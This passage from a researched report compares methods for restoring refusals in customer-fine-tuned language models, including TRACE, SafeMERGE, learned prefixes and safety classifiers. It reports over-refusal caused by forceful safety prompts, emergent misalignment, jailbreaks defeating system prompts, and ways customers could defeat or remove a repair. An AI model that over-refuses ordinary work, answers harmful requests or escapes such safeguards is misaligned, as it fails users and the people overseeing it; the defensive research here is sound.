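This study used only harmless customer data, so it is closer to ordinary customization than most studies are. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B answered 28.3% of the harmful requests in one test and got 78.2% of the maths right. SafeMERGE lowered the harmful response rate to 8.8%, below the base model's 11.3%, and left maths accuracy at 78.5%. RESTA lowered the harmful response rate to 11.9% but cut accuracy to 74.2%, and SafeLoRA lowered it to 15.1% with accuracy at 77.9%. RESTA did far worse on Qwen2.5 7B, where it cut accuracy from 77.0% to 56.3% and lowered the harmful response rate only from 22.1% to 18.3%.

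The test used to pick layers matters a good deal. When Djuhera and colleagues picked layers by how far they had moved rather than in which direction, Llama's maths accuracy fell to 42.1%. A customer's training can move a layer a long way for good reasons. The best thresholds fell in a fairly narrow range, roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so a provider might be able to choose one per base model instead of one per customer. The researchers tested the models only with direct harmful requests, not with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

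### Retraining on one refusal

Zhang and colleagues trained the customized model a little further on a single refusal. To choose the example, they collected 256 harmful requests, generated a refusal for each, and searched for the one that minimized

difference from the base model on harmful requests + difference from the customized model on task requests

plus a small penalty that keeps the search stable. The "difference" is between the probabilities that two models give to possible answers. So a good example makes the model behave like the base model when someone asks for something harmful, and like the customer's model the rest of the time. The winning example asked how to bypass system security checks and answered with a two-sentence refusal. Ten passes over it took a minute or two of computing time.

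After the repair, Llama 3.1 8B answered none of the harmful test requests, whether the customer had trained it on SQL, maths or summaries. The repair also worked after training on 1,000 harmful examples. Mistral 7B's harmful response rate fell to about 17% and Qwen2.5 7B's to about 10%, both lower than before any fine-tuning. Task scores changed by at most 0.3 points. The choice of refusal affected the result. On a damaged Llama 2, a refusal about malware left the harmful response rate at 16.4%, while the general one about security checks brought it to zero. Adding more refusals barely improved safety and began to hurt task performance.

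Zhang and colleagues explain the result using the gradient, the list of small weight changes that a training example would produce. In Llama 3.1, 20 of the thousands of directions available in each layer accounted for about 92% of the gradient's squared size. The gradient from the single refusal overlapped strongly with the average gradient over the whole set (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1). Different refusals seem to change the weights in much the same way, so one can replace the rest.

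This is also the only repair described here that someone could make without seeing the weights. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to repair the GPT-4.1 model they had weakened with SQL training. They used ten examples, the minimum the service allows, and the model's harmful response rate fell from 12.4% to 0. OpenAI's customers will lose that option in January 2027.

### One patch for every customer

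TRACE, the method from Li and colleagues, moves nearly all the work to a preparation stage that happens once per base model. The result is an adapter that the provider adds to every customized model, with no strength to choose:

deployed weights = customized weights + adapter

The provider doesn't know what its customers will train on, so it damages a copy of the base model and trains the adapter to undo the increasing damage. The provider needs three datasets: harmful requests with harmful answers, the same requests with refusals, and ordinary instructions with good answers. Li and colleagues used 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 ordinary instructions. The training alternates between two phases.

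**Phase A, damage the model.** The provider switches the adapter off and takes one small batch of harmful answers and one of ordinary answers. It updates all the model's weights, θ, to make both more likely:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η × ∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers, ordinary answers)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size. The model becomes slightly less safe and slightly better at ordinary tasks, as a customer's model might.

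**Phase B, train the patch.** The provider freezes the damaged weights and switches the adapter, φ, back on. It takes a batch of refusals and a batch of ordinary answers, and updates only the adapter:

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η′ × ∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals, ordinary answers)

where η′ is the adapter's own step size. Then it returns to phase A and damages the model a little more. After ten passes through the data, it throws the damaged model away and keeps the adapter.

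Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts left out. With an adapter trained only on the undamaged base model, a customized model gave safe answers to 16% of harmful requests. With one trained only on the final, most damaged version, it gave safe answers to 9%, and with the full method, 100%. When ordinary answers were left out of both phases, the patched model kept repeating the same tokens, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 68% to 25%, about what guessing would give. The full patch lowered that score by 0.3 points.

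### How the methods compare

Li and colleagues tested TRACE against six other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, using full fine-tuning throughout. Some of the six are described above. The others are EnchTable, which scales and adds a safety patch much as RESTA does, and SPF, which restricts the customer's training as it runs. They measured the safety rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a safe answer, so a safety rate of 90% is a harmful response rate of 10%.

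In the first comparison, the customers trained only on harmful data, from three datasets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. The figures are safety rates in per cent:

| Repair | Llama, 100 | Llama, 500 | Llama, 1,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 500 | Qwen, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| RESTA | 99 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| EnchTable | 100 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
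| SafeLoRA | 18 | 8 | 23 | 4 | 53 | 38 |
| Safe Delta | 18 | 12 | 15 | 44 | 15 | 21 |
| SPF | 11 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One example | 100 | 67 | 13 | 36 | 53 | 2 |
| TRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the second, the customers mixed harmful examples into a real task. Each cell gives the safety rate, then task accuracy:

| Repair | Llama, summaries | Llama, SQL | Llama, maths | Qwen, summaries | Qwen, SQL | Qwen, maths |
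|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 47 | 20 / 76 | 12 / 40 | 2 / 50 | 4 / 77 | 1 / 59 |
| RESTA | 13 / 48 | 21 / 76 | 21 / 43 | 30 / 49 | 4 / 78 | 50 / 63 |
| EnchTable | 14 / 48 | 21 / 77 | 22 / 43 | 24 / 50 | 5 / 78 | 44 / 64 |
| SafeLoRA | 83 / 8 | 93 / 49 | 92 / 33 | 86 / 50 | 68 / 90 | 99 / 67 |
| Safe Delta | 98 / 37 | 98 / 69 | 98 / 2 | 100 / 44 | 100 / 61 | 100 / 78 |
| SPF | 20 / 45 | 20 / 67 | 15 / 29 | 3 / 49 | 5 / 74 | 4 / 56 |
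| One example | 47 / 47 | 35 / 75 | 33 / 40 | 24 / 49 | 7 / 77 | 40 / 58 |
| TRACE | 100 / 47 | 98 / 77 | 100 / 40 | 98 / 50 | 94 / 78 | 100 / 57 |

SafeLoRA and Safe Delta made the mixed models much safer, but sometimes made them worse at the customer's task. SafeLoRA cut Llama's summary score from 47% to 8%, and Safe Delta cut its maths accuracy from 40% to 2%. On Qwen, Safe Delta raised maths accuracy from 59% to 78%, perhaps because the customer's training had damaged the model's existing maths skills and the repair restored some of them. It would be hard to predict whether a repair would help or harm a given customer's task.

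When the customers' data were entirely harmless, TRACE changed accuracy by half a point at most, and RESTA and EnchTable changed it by about three points at most. But SafeLoRA reduced Llama's SQL accuracy from 81% to 53%, and Safe Delta reduced Qwen's maths accuracy from 42% to 20%.

Li and colleagues used RESTA at a strength of 1, twice that of Bhardwaj and colleagues, so a low setting does not explain its poor safety rates. When they tried a range of strengths, RESTA's safety rate rose from 10.5% to 74.4% as the strength increased, while task accuracy fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. The safety rates come from a model trained on harmful data, and the accuracy figures from one trained on harmless summaries. The results therefore show what happens when a provider uses one strength for both customers, as with A and B above, not what would happen to a single model.

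TRACE reached 99.7% safety with 50.4% accuracy on the same pair. When the researchers replaced the usual safety vector in RESTA's formula with TRACE's adapter, RESTA reached 97.8% safety with 46.3% accuracy. Much of RESTA's weakness therefore seems to come from its usual safety vector rather than from the method of adding it.

TRACE is also quick to apply. The last column below shows the time for the 200 failing models in the earlier example, calculated from the measured times for Llama. It excludes the time to load and save the models.

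| Repair | Preparation per base model | Work per customized model | Total for 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 1,245 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 22 minutes |
| RESTA | 140 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 25 minutes |
| One example | none | 15 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Safe Delta | 217 seconds | 27 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| SafeLoRA | 218 seconds | 123 seconds | 6.9 hours |
| EnchTable | 140 seconds | 430 seconds | 24 hours |
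| SPF | none | 2,343 seconds | 130 hours |

For most of these methods, computing time is unlikely to decide the matter. Testing 200 repaired models would probably take longer than repairing them.

A more serious reason for caution is that each team tested its own method against rivals and found its own better. Hsu and colleagues found SafeLoRA better overall than the defences they compared it with, Djuhera and colleagues found SafeMERGE better than SafeLoRA and RESTA, and Li and colleagues found TRACE better than all the methods they compared it with, which did not include SafeMERGE. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, which might make an independent comparison easier.

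### Why the one-example results disagree

Zhang and colleagues fully restored Llama's safety with one refusal example. When Li and colleagues tried this, the safety rate ranged from 2% to 100% across their 12 settings, and from 13% to 100% on Llama alone. Both teams used Llama 3.1 8B and nearly the same refusal, so the model and the example don't explain the difference on Llama.

The amount of harmful training data does not by itself explain why repair results differ. Zhang and colleagues brought Llama back to a harmful response rate of zero after it was trained on 1,000 harmful examples, whereas Li and colleagues got a safety rate of 13% after training on the same number. But the examples came from different datasets, and one dataset may have changed the weights more than the other.

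The customers' training is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues trained all the weights, while Zhang and colleagues may have used adapters. If so, Zhang and colleagues' models would probably have drifted less, and ten passes over one refusal might have been enough to repair them. The one-example repair also worked less well after longer customer training, which fits this explanation. On a Qwen model trained on 100 harmful examples, its safety rate fell from 36% to 23% when Li and colleagues extended the customer's training from 5 passes to 30. TRACE's safety rate never fell below 98.7% in the same test.

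The two teams also used different harmful requests and different judges, and the choice of judge can change the results a lot. Li and colleagues used classifiers built to detect unsafe text, which rated only 2% to 18% of answers safe when the model had trained on harmful data and had not been repaired. When they used a general language model to judge some of the same settings, it classed 23% to 58% of the unrepaired models' answers as refusals. A refusal should count as a safe answer, so the two sets of results clearly conflict. The classifiers may also have rated too many answers unsafe after the one-example repair, but the researchers report the second judge's results only for TRACE and for no repair. TRACE did well with both judges, with a refusal rate of at least 94% under the second.

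The teams disagree about side effects too. Zhang and colleagues saw no loss on SQL, but in the retest the repair cut Llama's SQL accuracy from 81% to 19%. Li and colleagues scored the structure of each query, which is stricter than counting matching words. The stricter scoring can't fully explain the difference, though, because by the same measure a Llama model trained on SQL mixed with harmful examples lost only one point. The repair may be unstable, working well on one run and badly on the next. It takes few resources, so it is worth trying first, as long as the provider tests the result on each model and keeps the old weights.

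### What TRACE leaves untested

TRACE has the best results of any repair here, but the evidence has several gaps. The most important for ordinary customers is that Li and colleagues report safety rates only for models whose training data included harmful examples. For models trained on harmless data alone, they report task accuracy but not safety. Milder damage should be easier to undo, but the patch was learned from a model being trained on harmful answers, and harmless training might weaken refusals somewhat differently. Li and colleagues also tested only fully fine-tuned models, although many customers use adapters.

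The patched model may also handle ambiguous requests badly. Every harmful request in the patch's training data had the same one-sentence refusal, and the tests used requests that were clearly harmful or clearly innocent. Li and colleagues leave the requests in between to future work, including whether the patched model refuses too many or too few of them. A question about dangerous drug combinations, for example, might come from a nurse or from someone planning to hurt a relative, and the original safety training used many examples to teach the model how to handle such requests. A patched model with a perfect safety rate could still refuse questions that a clinic's staff ask every day.

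The researchers also did not test the patch against customers who try to defeat it. Someone could submit many training jobs with different data and settings until one produced a model that still answered harmful requests after patching. Li and colleagues argue that this would cost too much to be practical. That may be true of large models, but each job in their tests was fairly small, and a determined customer might need only one success. The provider could limit the number of jobs or look for customers who keep submitting similar ones.

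Both models in the study have fewer than ten billion weights, so it's unclear whether an adapter of the same relative size would be enough for a much larger model. The study also varied how long customers trained but not how large their training steps were, which some services let customers choose.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

All the repairs so far aim to restore refusals. There is no obvious reason they would fix emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task gives harmful answers to innocent questions, because refusing those questions would not be a good response either.

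Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers may work better. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restored its alignment. They also compared the model's internal activations before and after the narrow training, and found several patterns that they associate with misaligned personas. One of these, a toxic persona, affected the misalignment most. Its strength could also be used to predict which models would become misaligned, so a provider with access to the activations might use it to decide which models need this repair.

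Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adjusting a single pattern could bring a misaligned model's rate of bad answers almost back to normal, or make an aligned model misaligned up to 62% of the time. This supports the idea that the fault is fairly compact, which would help explain why a few hundred examples can correct it.

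A provider that retrains a model this way should check its refusals afterwards. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 100 harmless examples were enough to badly weaken a model's refusals, so a few hundred might fix the misalignment but also weaken refusals. Including some refusals among the examples would be a sensible precaution, but it needs testing.

### Preventing the damage instead

Providers could try to prevent fine-tuning from damaging models instead of repairing them afterwards. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) defines the goal as improving the model on the customer's task while keeping its behaviour on harmful requests unchanged. Some methods harden the base model before customers get it, while others change the customer's training. The simplest change to training is to add safety examples to the customer's data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded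 in Capability* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, AsFT, which keeps each training step in line with a safe direction in the weights.

Some of these methods work well. In tests by Djuhera and colleagues, adding safety examples to the maths data lowered Llama 3.1's harmful response rate from 28.3% to 12.5%, compared with 15.1% for SafeLoRA. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues on SQL data, STAR-DSS, which adjusts the training token by token, lowered Llama 2's rate from 15.4% to zero with almost no loss of performance on the task. It took 2.45 hours of extra computing time, compared with about a minute for the one-example repair. Vaccine, which hardens the base model, lowered the rate only to 14.6%.

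Other results are weaker evidence against prevention than they seem. Hsu and colleagues found that adding safety examples lowered the rate only from 86.7% to 80% when the customer trained on general instructions. But they added about ten safety examples to roughly 50,000 others, and they note that the method needs enough safety examples to work. SPF's weak results in the tables above are harder to dismiss, because they come from full fine-tuning on a lot of harmful data, where Li and colleagues argue that training restrictions can eventually fail.

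Prevention also comes too late for models that customers are already using. A provider can harden its next base model, but the 200 failing models all came from the old one. And a customer who downloads the weights can leave out the safety examples, on purpose or because nobody mentioned them.

A provider that runs the training itself can add safety examples to every job and also repair models afterward. Adding the examples requires few extra resources and should reduce the number of models that need repair, though probably not to zero. Llama still answered 12.5% of the requests in its test, more than twice the 5% limit in the earlier example, though that limit applied to a different set of requests.

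## Adding a repair without changing the weights

Every repair in the previous section requires access to the customized model's weights or to a service that will train the model further. Customers who have neither can still add a repair outside the model. A revised system prompt adds safety rules to the instructions the model receives before each conversation. A learned prefix goes in the same place but consists of numbers instead of words. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads the request, the answer or both, and substitutes a refusal if it finds something harmful.

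The choice depends on what someone controls. A customer who can edit a hosted assistant's instructions, but can't run software between the assistant and its users, can use only the system prompt. A security team that manages a company's network gateway, but neither the model nor its instructions, can use only the classifier. A learned prefix is never the only option available, because anyone who can add one can also add a written prompt. But it may be the only one that works on a phone or a factory computer, if a written prompt has proved too weak and there is no memory for a second model.

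### Rewriting the system prompt

A new system prompt takes effect at once and costs almost nothing, but it is a weak repair. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested a short safety prompt on three models they had fine-tuned on harmless instructions. The prompt lowered the harmful response rate from 68–70% to 28–57%. It made no difference against three kinds of jailbreak, and every attack succeeded.

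More forceful wording can cause over-refusal. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a prompt that primed the model to refuse raised its refusal rate on 100 harmless requests from 8% to 39%. The model also refused 86% of 400 requests from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards, because fine-tuned models were much less safe on inputs formatted like their training examples. This conflicts with Microsoft's advice to keep the training instructions. A customer who adds a safety paragraph to the old instructions partly follows both recommendations, and should test both refusals and task performance.

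### Learning a prefix

Before a model does anything else, it turns each token of its input into a vector, which in Llama 2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. A written prompt can use only the vectors that belong to real tokens. A learned prefix can use any numbers at all, and training picks them. Arif and colleagues call theirs a policy patch. It consists of 50 vectors placed before the input, and they train it as follows, with the model's own weights frozen:

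1. Start from the vectors of a short safety instruction, which worked better than starting from random numbers.
2. Collect answers from a safer model and adjust the prefix to make the flawed model more likely to give them.
3. Pair each safe answer with the flawed model's own bad answer to the same request, and adjust the prefix to favour the safe one.

The last step uses a method called direct preference optimization. For each pair it minimizes

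loss = −log σ(β × (gain on the safe answer − gain on the bad answer))

where the gain is how much the prefix raises the log-probability of an answer, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. Imitation alone left the toxicity of the answers close to where it started, and preference training alone made the text much less fluent.

The safer model only has to supply text, so it can be a different model accessed through a paid service. Training the prefix still requires access to the flawed model's weights, even though they don't change.

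Arif and colleagues report that the patch is 0.003% of the size of Llama 2 7B. This is correct, since the patch contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers and the model has about 6.7 billion weights. They give the patch's file size as 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the whole model, although the patch's numbers would need only 0.8 megabytes at four bytes each.

They tested separate prefixes for three problems. For toxicity, the figure is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. For gender bias, it is the share of continuations containing gendered words, and for refusals it is the harmful response rate on 320 requests. All figures are per cent:

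| Problem and model | Unpatched | Safety instruction | Learned prefix | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama 2 7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxicity, Aya 23 8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Bias, Llama 2 7B | 29 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias, Vicuna 7B | 31 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias, Vicuna 13B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, Gemma 2 9B | 68.0 | 40.3 | 0 | 0 |
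| Refusals, Mistral 7B | 70.0 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, Llama 3 8B | 68.0 | 28.1 | 0 | 0 |

The prefix clearly has a much larger effect than the written instruction, but some of these results look better than they are. In another experiment in the same study, the toxicity prefix for Llama 2 left a rate of 43%, not 12.5%, so the result may vary a lot between training runs. The bias prefix seems to have damaged the model's writing. Given one sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting things, the patched Vicuna 7B continued both with nearly the same lines about a sociable person who loves to travel. These lines are fluent and contain no gendered words, so neither measure would show the problem.

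The refusal prefix matters most here because it repairs models weakened by harmless fine-tuning. It also stopped all the jailbreaks that had defeated the written instruction. However, it was trained only on harmful requests paired with refusals, and Arif and colleagues don't report how often the patched models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused every request would also stop all of those jailbreaks. They did test general knowledge after applying the toxicity patches, and scores on a multiple-choice test fell by less than a point for the two Llama models but by 5.4 points for Aya.

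Adding one prefix after another works poorly. When Arif and colleagues trained prefixes for toxicity, bias and refusals in turn and used all three together, the model gave safe answers to every harmful request, but its toxic rate rose from 43% to 93%. Training a single prefix on the three problems in sequence brought the toxic rate to 85%. Averaging three separate prefixes left it at 99% and did not improve refusals. A provider that issues a new prefix for each new problem would have to retest all the old ones.

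### Whether one prefix would suit every customer

Arif and colleagues trained each refusal prefix on the same fine-tuned model it was meant to repair. They did not test whether a prefix trained on a released model would work on a customer's derivative of it. Their toxicity prefix took about 1.7 GPU-hours to train, so making one for each of the 200 failing models in the earlier example would take about 340 GPU-hours. A shared prefix would need to be trained only once.

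There is some evidence that learned vectors carry over between models. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), vectors trained to help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in images also helped the newer Qwen3.5-9B, though by only 0.8 points. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), Su, Wang and colleagues moved prefixes between different language models by converting them with a learned projection. A customized model is usually much closer to its base than these models are to each other, so it is more plausible that the two could share a prefix.

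But a safe base model already refuses harmful requests, so a prefix trained on it would have almost nothing to correct. TRACE's adapter had the same problem when trained only on the undamaged model. A provider would probably have to train the shared prefix on several deliberately weakened copies of the base model, then test it on customized models not used in training.

### Generating a classifier for each model

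*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) did run that kind of test, with a different repair. It attaches a small network to the customized model. This network uses the model's internal activations to score each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Requests that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the customized model answers the rest as usual.

Training a side network for every customer would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues train another network, called a hypernetwork, to generate them:

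1. Fine-tune copies of the base model on 18 datasets that stand in for customers' data.
2. Train a side network for each copy, using about 7,000 harmful examples and harmless requests from that copy's dataset.
3. Compute a fingerprint of each copy, and train the hypernetwork to predict the side network's weights from it.
4. For a new customized model, compute the fingerprint and generate its side network, which takes less than a minute on one GPU.

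The fingerprint has one vector for each layer of the model:

aₗ = (1/50) × Σ hₗ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is one of 50 sample prompts from the customer's field and hₗ(xᵢ) is the activation at layer l after the last token. Fine-tuning shifts these averages, and the hypernetwork learns how the side network should change to match.

Aliev and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, each time with a hypernetwork that had not been trained on that dataset. Before the repair, the average harmful response rate was 22 to 23% for Llama 3 8B and 19 to 31% for Qwen2 7B, depending on the set of harmful requests. Afterwards, no model exceeded 0.7%. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. Llama lost more, about 3.5 points each, on sorting news articles and on general instructions. Some news articles describe violence, which might have triggered refusals. In the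 same study, the one-example repair cut Llama's average accuracy to 54.0%, further evidence that it can be unstable.

Side networks generated for models trained with adapters also worked on fully fine-tuned models, where the average harmful response rate fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. This helps providers whose customers use both kinds of model. It also suggests that the side network doesn't depend closely on the exact model, and that one shared by all customers might work nearly as well. Sharing one would save storage, since each side network adds 3–4% to the size of the model. That is roughly half a gigabyte for an 8-billion-weight model, so 200 of them would take over 100 gigabytes.

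When Aliev and colleagues trained without the general-instruction datasets, the harmful response rate on the held-out models rose from 0.05% to 4.88%.

The tests used direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and the harmless requests came mostly from exams and standard exercises. As with TRACE, that leaves ambiguous requests largely untested. HyperSafe checks only the request, so it would let through an innocent question that a model with emergent misalignment answers harmfully.

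### General-purpose classifiers

Most companies would probably start instead with a ready-made classifier that works with any model, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Aliev and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion weights, missed 6.5% and 6.7% of the requests in two sets of harmful requests, while HyperSafe missed 0% in both. Llama Guard missed 53.6% in a third set, but HyperSafe's harmful examples came from that set's training portion. These comparisons probably overstate HyperSafe's advantage. Llama Guard's figures appear to count every request it failed to flag, although the model it was protecting would have refused some of them.

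False alarms can be a bigger problem than misses, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose the help desk from the earlier example, which receives 500 harmful requests a month and answers 30 of them, also receives 100,000 harmless ones. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard rejected 1.37% of ordinary instructions. At that rate, it would block 1,370 harmless requests a month to prevent at most 30 harmful answers. The versions of *PGuard* (2026) blocked between 3.69% and 5.05% of harmless requests in real traffic, which would be 3,690 to 5,050 a month. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how harmful the 30 answers are.

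Much lower refusal rates are possible for a narrow range of topics. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% of real traffic. It runs a check that needs very little compute on every conversation, and a more demanding one only if the first flags something suspicious. This system costs a fortieth as much as a single-stage version, which cost about 50% more than the 2025 classifiers. Together, these figures suggest an added cost of around 1%. A help desk that also has to block fraud and harassment is unlikely to get a refusal rate as low as 0.05%, because ordinary conversation comes much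 closer to those topics.

A classifier usually adds little delay. Those in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) took an average of 22 to 85 milliseconds per request, depending on the model and hardware. A customer can't judge a classifier's accuracy by its speed, however. Two of them took about 22 milliseconds, but one wrongly blocked 85 of 238 harmless requests and the other blocked only one.

### Updating a classifier after a new attack

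A provider can protect all its customers' models at once by retraining one classifier, without changing the models themselves. The best figures on how long this takes come from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates a classifier with 1.7 billion weights. A person confirms that a new kind of attack or harmful content is getting through, and supplies at least 30 examples. Software then writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, checks them, and retrains the classifier from scratch on the new and old data.

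An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language for which the software could not write good examples. The updates also fixed some very large gaps in the six cases that Ming and colleagues studied in detail. On one kind of misinformation, the classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, rose from 22 to 99 out of 100.

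The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone notices the attack, and a release review can add more time. Sangfor's process handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it could miss an attack spread over a long conversation.

Other methods need even less human work. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) retrained a jailbreak detector every week on its own labels, with no new human ones. The share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. In *Rapid Response* (2024), training a classifier on one example of each new attack method cut the attacks' success rate more than fifteenfold, but refusals of harmless requests generally rose as the defences adapted.

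Updates can also loosen a classifier. Anthropic added a new classifier when it brought back its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026, and *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported that it could cause false positives. In August, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A provider can make such corrections quickly, so a classifier is a useful stopgap while it prepares a repair to the weights.

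### If the customer removes the repair

An outer repair leaves the weakened weights in place, so if a customer removes the repair, the harmful response rate should return to its old level. That level was 68–70% for the models that Arif and colleagues repaired with a prefix. A provider that hosts the model can run a classifier in its own service, where customers can't remove it. The provider has less control over the system prompt, which customers normally write themselves. A customer who downloads the weights can choose not to load the classifier or the prefix.

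Accidental loss of the patch is probably more common than deliberate removal. A developer might build a second application on the same model and write a new system prompt without the safety rules. A developer might also copy a checkpoint to another region without its prefix, whereas a patch in the weights would be copied with the checkpoint.

Further fine-tuning can also weaken an outer repair even if nobody removes it. A prefix or side network is fitted to the old weights, and the fine-tuned model may respond to it differently. HyperSafe can generate a new side network in under a minute, but someone has to know that the model has changed. A classifier that reads only text avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to the model's weights.

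A host can check for missing repairs by regularly sending a few harmful requests through each finished application, with its real system prompt and filters. If an application starts answering requests it used to refuse, the host should check whether the repair is still in place. Customers who run the models on their own machines have to do this testing themselves.

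## Testing a patch for regressions

A patch can leave part of the fault in place or cause a regression, which is a failure in something that worked before the patch. No one seems to have published counts of how often either happens to customized models. These problems are better documented in software, because open-source projects keep a public history of every change, which researchers can search for fixes that needed a second fix.

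### How often software fixes fail

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs in released versions of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. Concurrency bugs, in which tasks running at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest to fix correctly, and 39% of their fixes were incorrect. The people who wrote and reviewed the incorrect fixes usually knew too little about the code. Developers who had never worked on the files involved wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

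Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 published security flaws in 682 open-source projects. They then searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same flaw or the original fix, and found more than one change for 22% of the flaws. Developers often deliver a single fix in pieces, so Li and Paxson excluded the flaws whose changes all came within 24 hours. They read the changes for a random 50 of the remaining 440 flaws. The original fix was incomplete in 26 cases and had introduced a new error in 17; four cases had both problems.

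Scaled up to all the flaws, this means about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% caused regressions. About 11% had at least one of these problems, since some had both. A sample of 50 is small, so the 7% could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 9%. The true rates are probably higher, because the search could find a follow-up only if its description mentioned the flaw or the earlier fix. For the same reason, the lower percentages don't show that security fixes are more reliable than the fixes in the operating-system study.

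Incomplete fixes also took much longer to correct than regressions, with a median gap before the next fix of about six months, compared with 33 days. Users complain when a feature stops working, but a security hole that is still partly open may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The same is likely with models. A clinic's staff will report a model that refuses their ordinary questions, but someone who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to report it.

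Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, studied how such fixes go wrong. They searched 17 bug trackers and databases for Linux security fixes already described as incomplete or incorrect, and found 26. This search can't give a failure rate because it didn't count all fixes. The 12% they quote for security fixes in general appears to be the sum of Li and Paxson's 7% and 5%, which counts some fixes twice.

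The fixes failed for different reasons. Some developers fixed the visible crash but missed its cause. Some fixed the faulty code in one place and overlooked similar code elsewhere, as when a fix covered several file systems but left out one called tmpfs. Others understood the problem but made a new mistake while fixing it. One developer reset the wrong variable, and the error took 1,564 days to correct, though most of the 26 were found within 50 to 200 days.

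The fix for a regression can cause another regression. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, traced 1,579 regressions and found chains of this kind. A bug in a chain took about 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated regression. One chain of three bugs in the code for Intel graphics chips lasted 290 days.

### How much of this applies to models

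The software percentages don't carry over directly to models. A software fix usually either removes the vulnerability or doesn't, whereas a model patch might lower the harmful response rate from 30% to 5%. By the software standard that patch is incomplete, and so is nearly every repair described so far. Nearly every patch to the weights will also make some answer worse, whereas the median security fix in Li and Paxson's study changed only seven lines of code. For a model, it makes more sense to measure how much harm remains and how many answers got worse than to ask whether the patch failed.

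The failures may also be less independent than those of separate software fixes. If 5% of 200 separate fixes cause regressions, about ten need more work. If a provider adds one shared adapter to 200 models and the adapter has a flaw, all 200 customers could have the same problem on the same day.

The causes of failure carry over better from software patches to model patches. A patch can treat a symptom, for example by teaching the model to open with an apology when a request uses the usual wording. It can miss a similar case elsewhere, as RESTA did when a safety vector made from English questions worked less well in Vietnamese. It can also introduce a new fault, usually over-refusal. Yin and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar code has a parallel too, since a provider's engineers know the base model well but may know very little about what the customer uses it for.

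### Counting what a patch breaks

An average score can hide regressions, because new successes cancel them out. Suppose the owner of a help-desk model has 1,000 old questions with known answers, and runs them through the model before and after a patch:

| | Right after the patch | Wrong after the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
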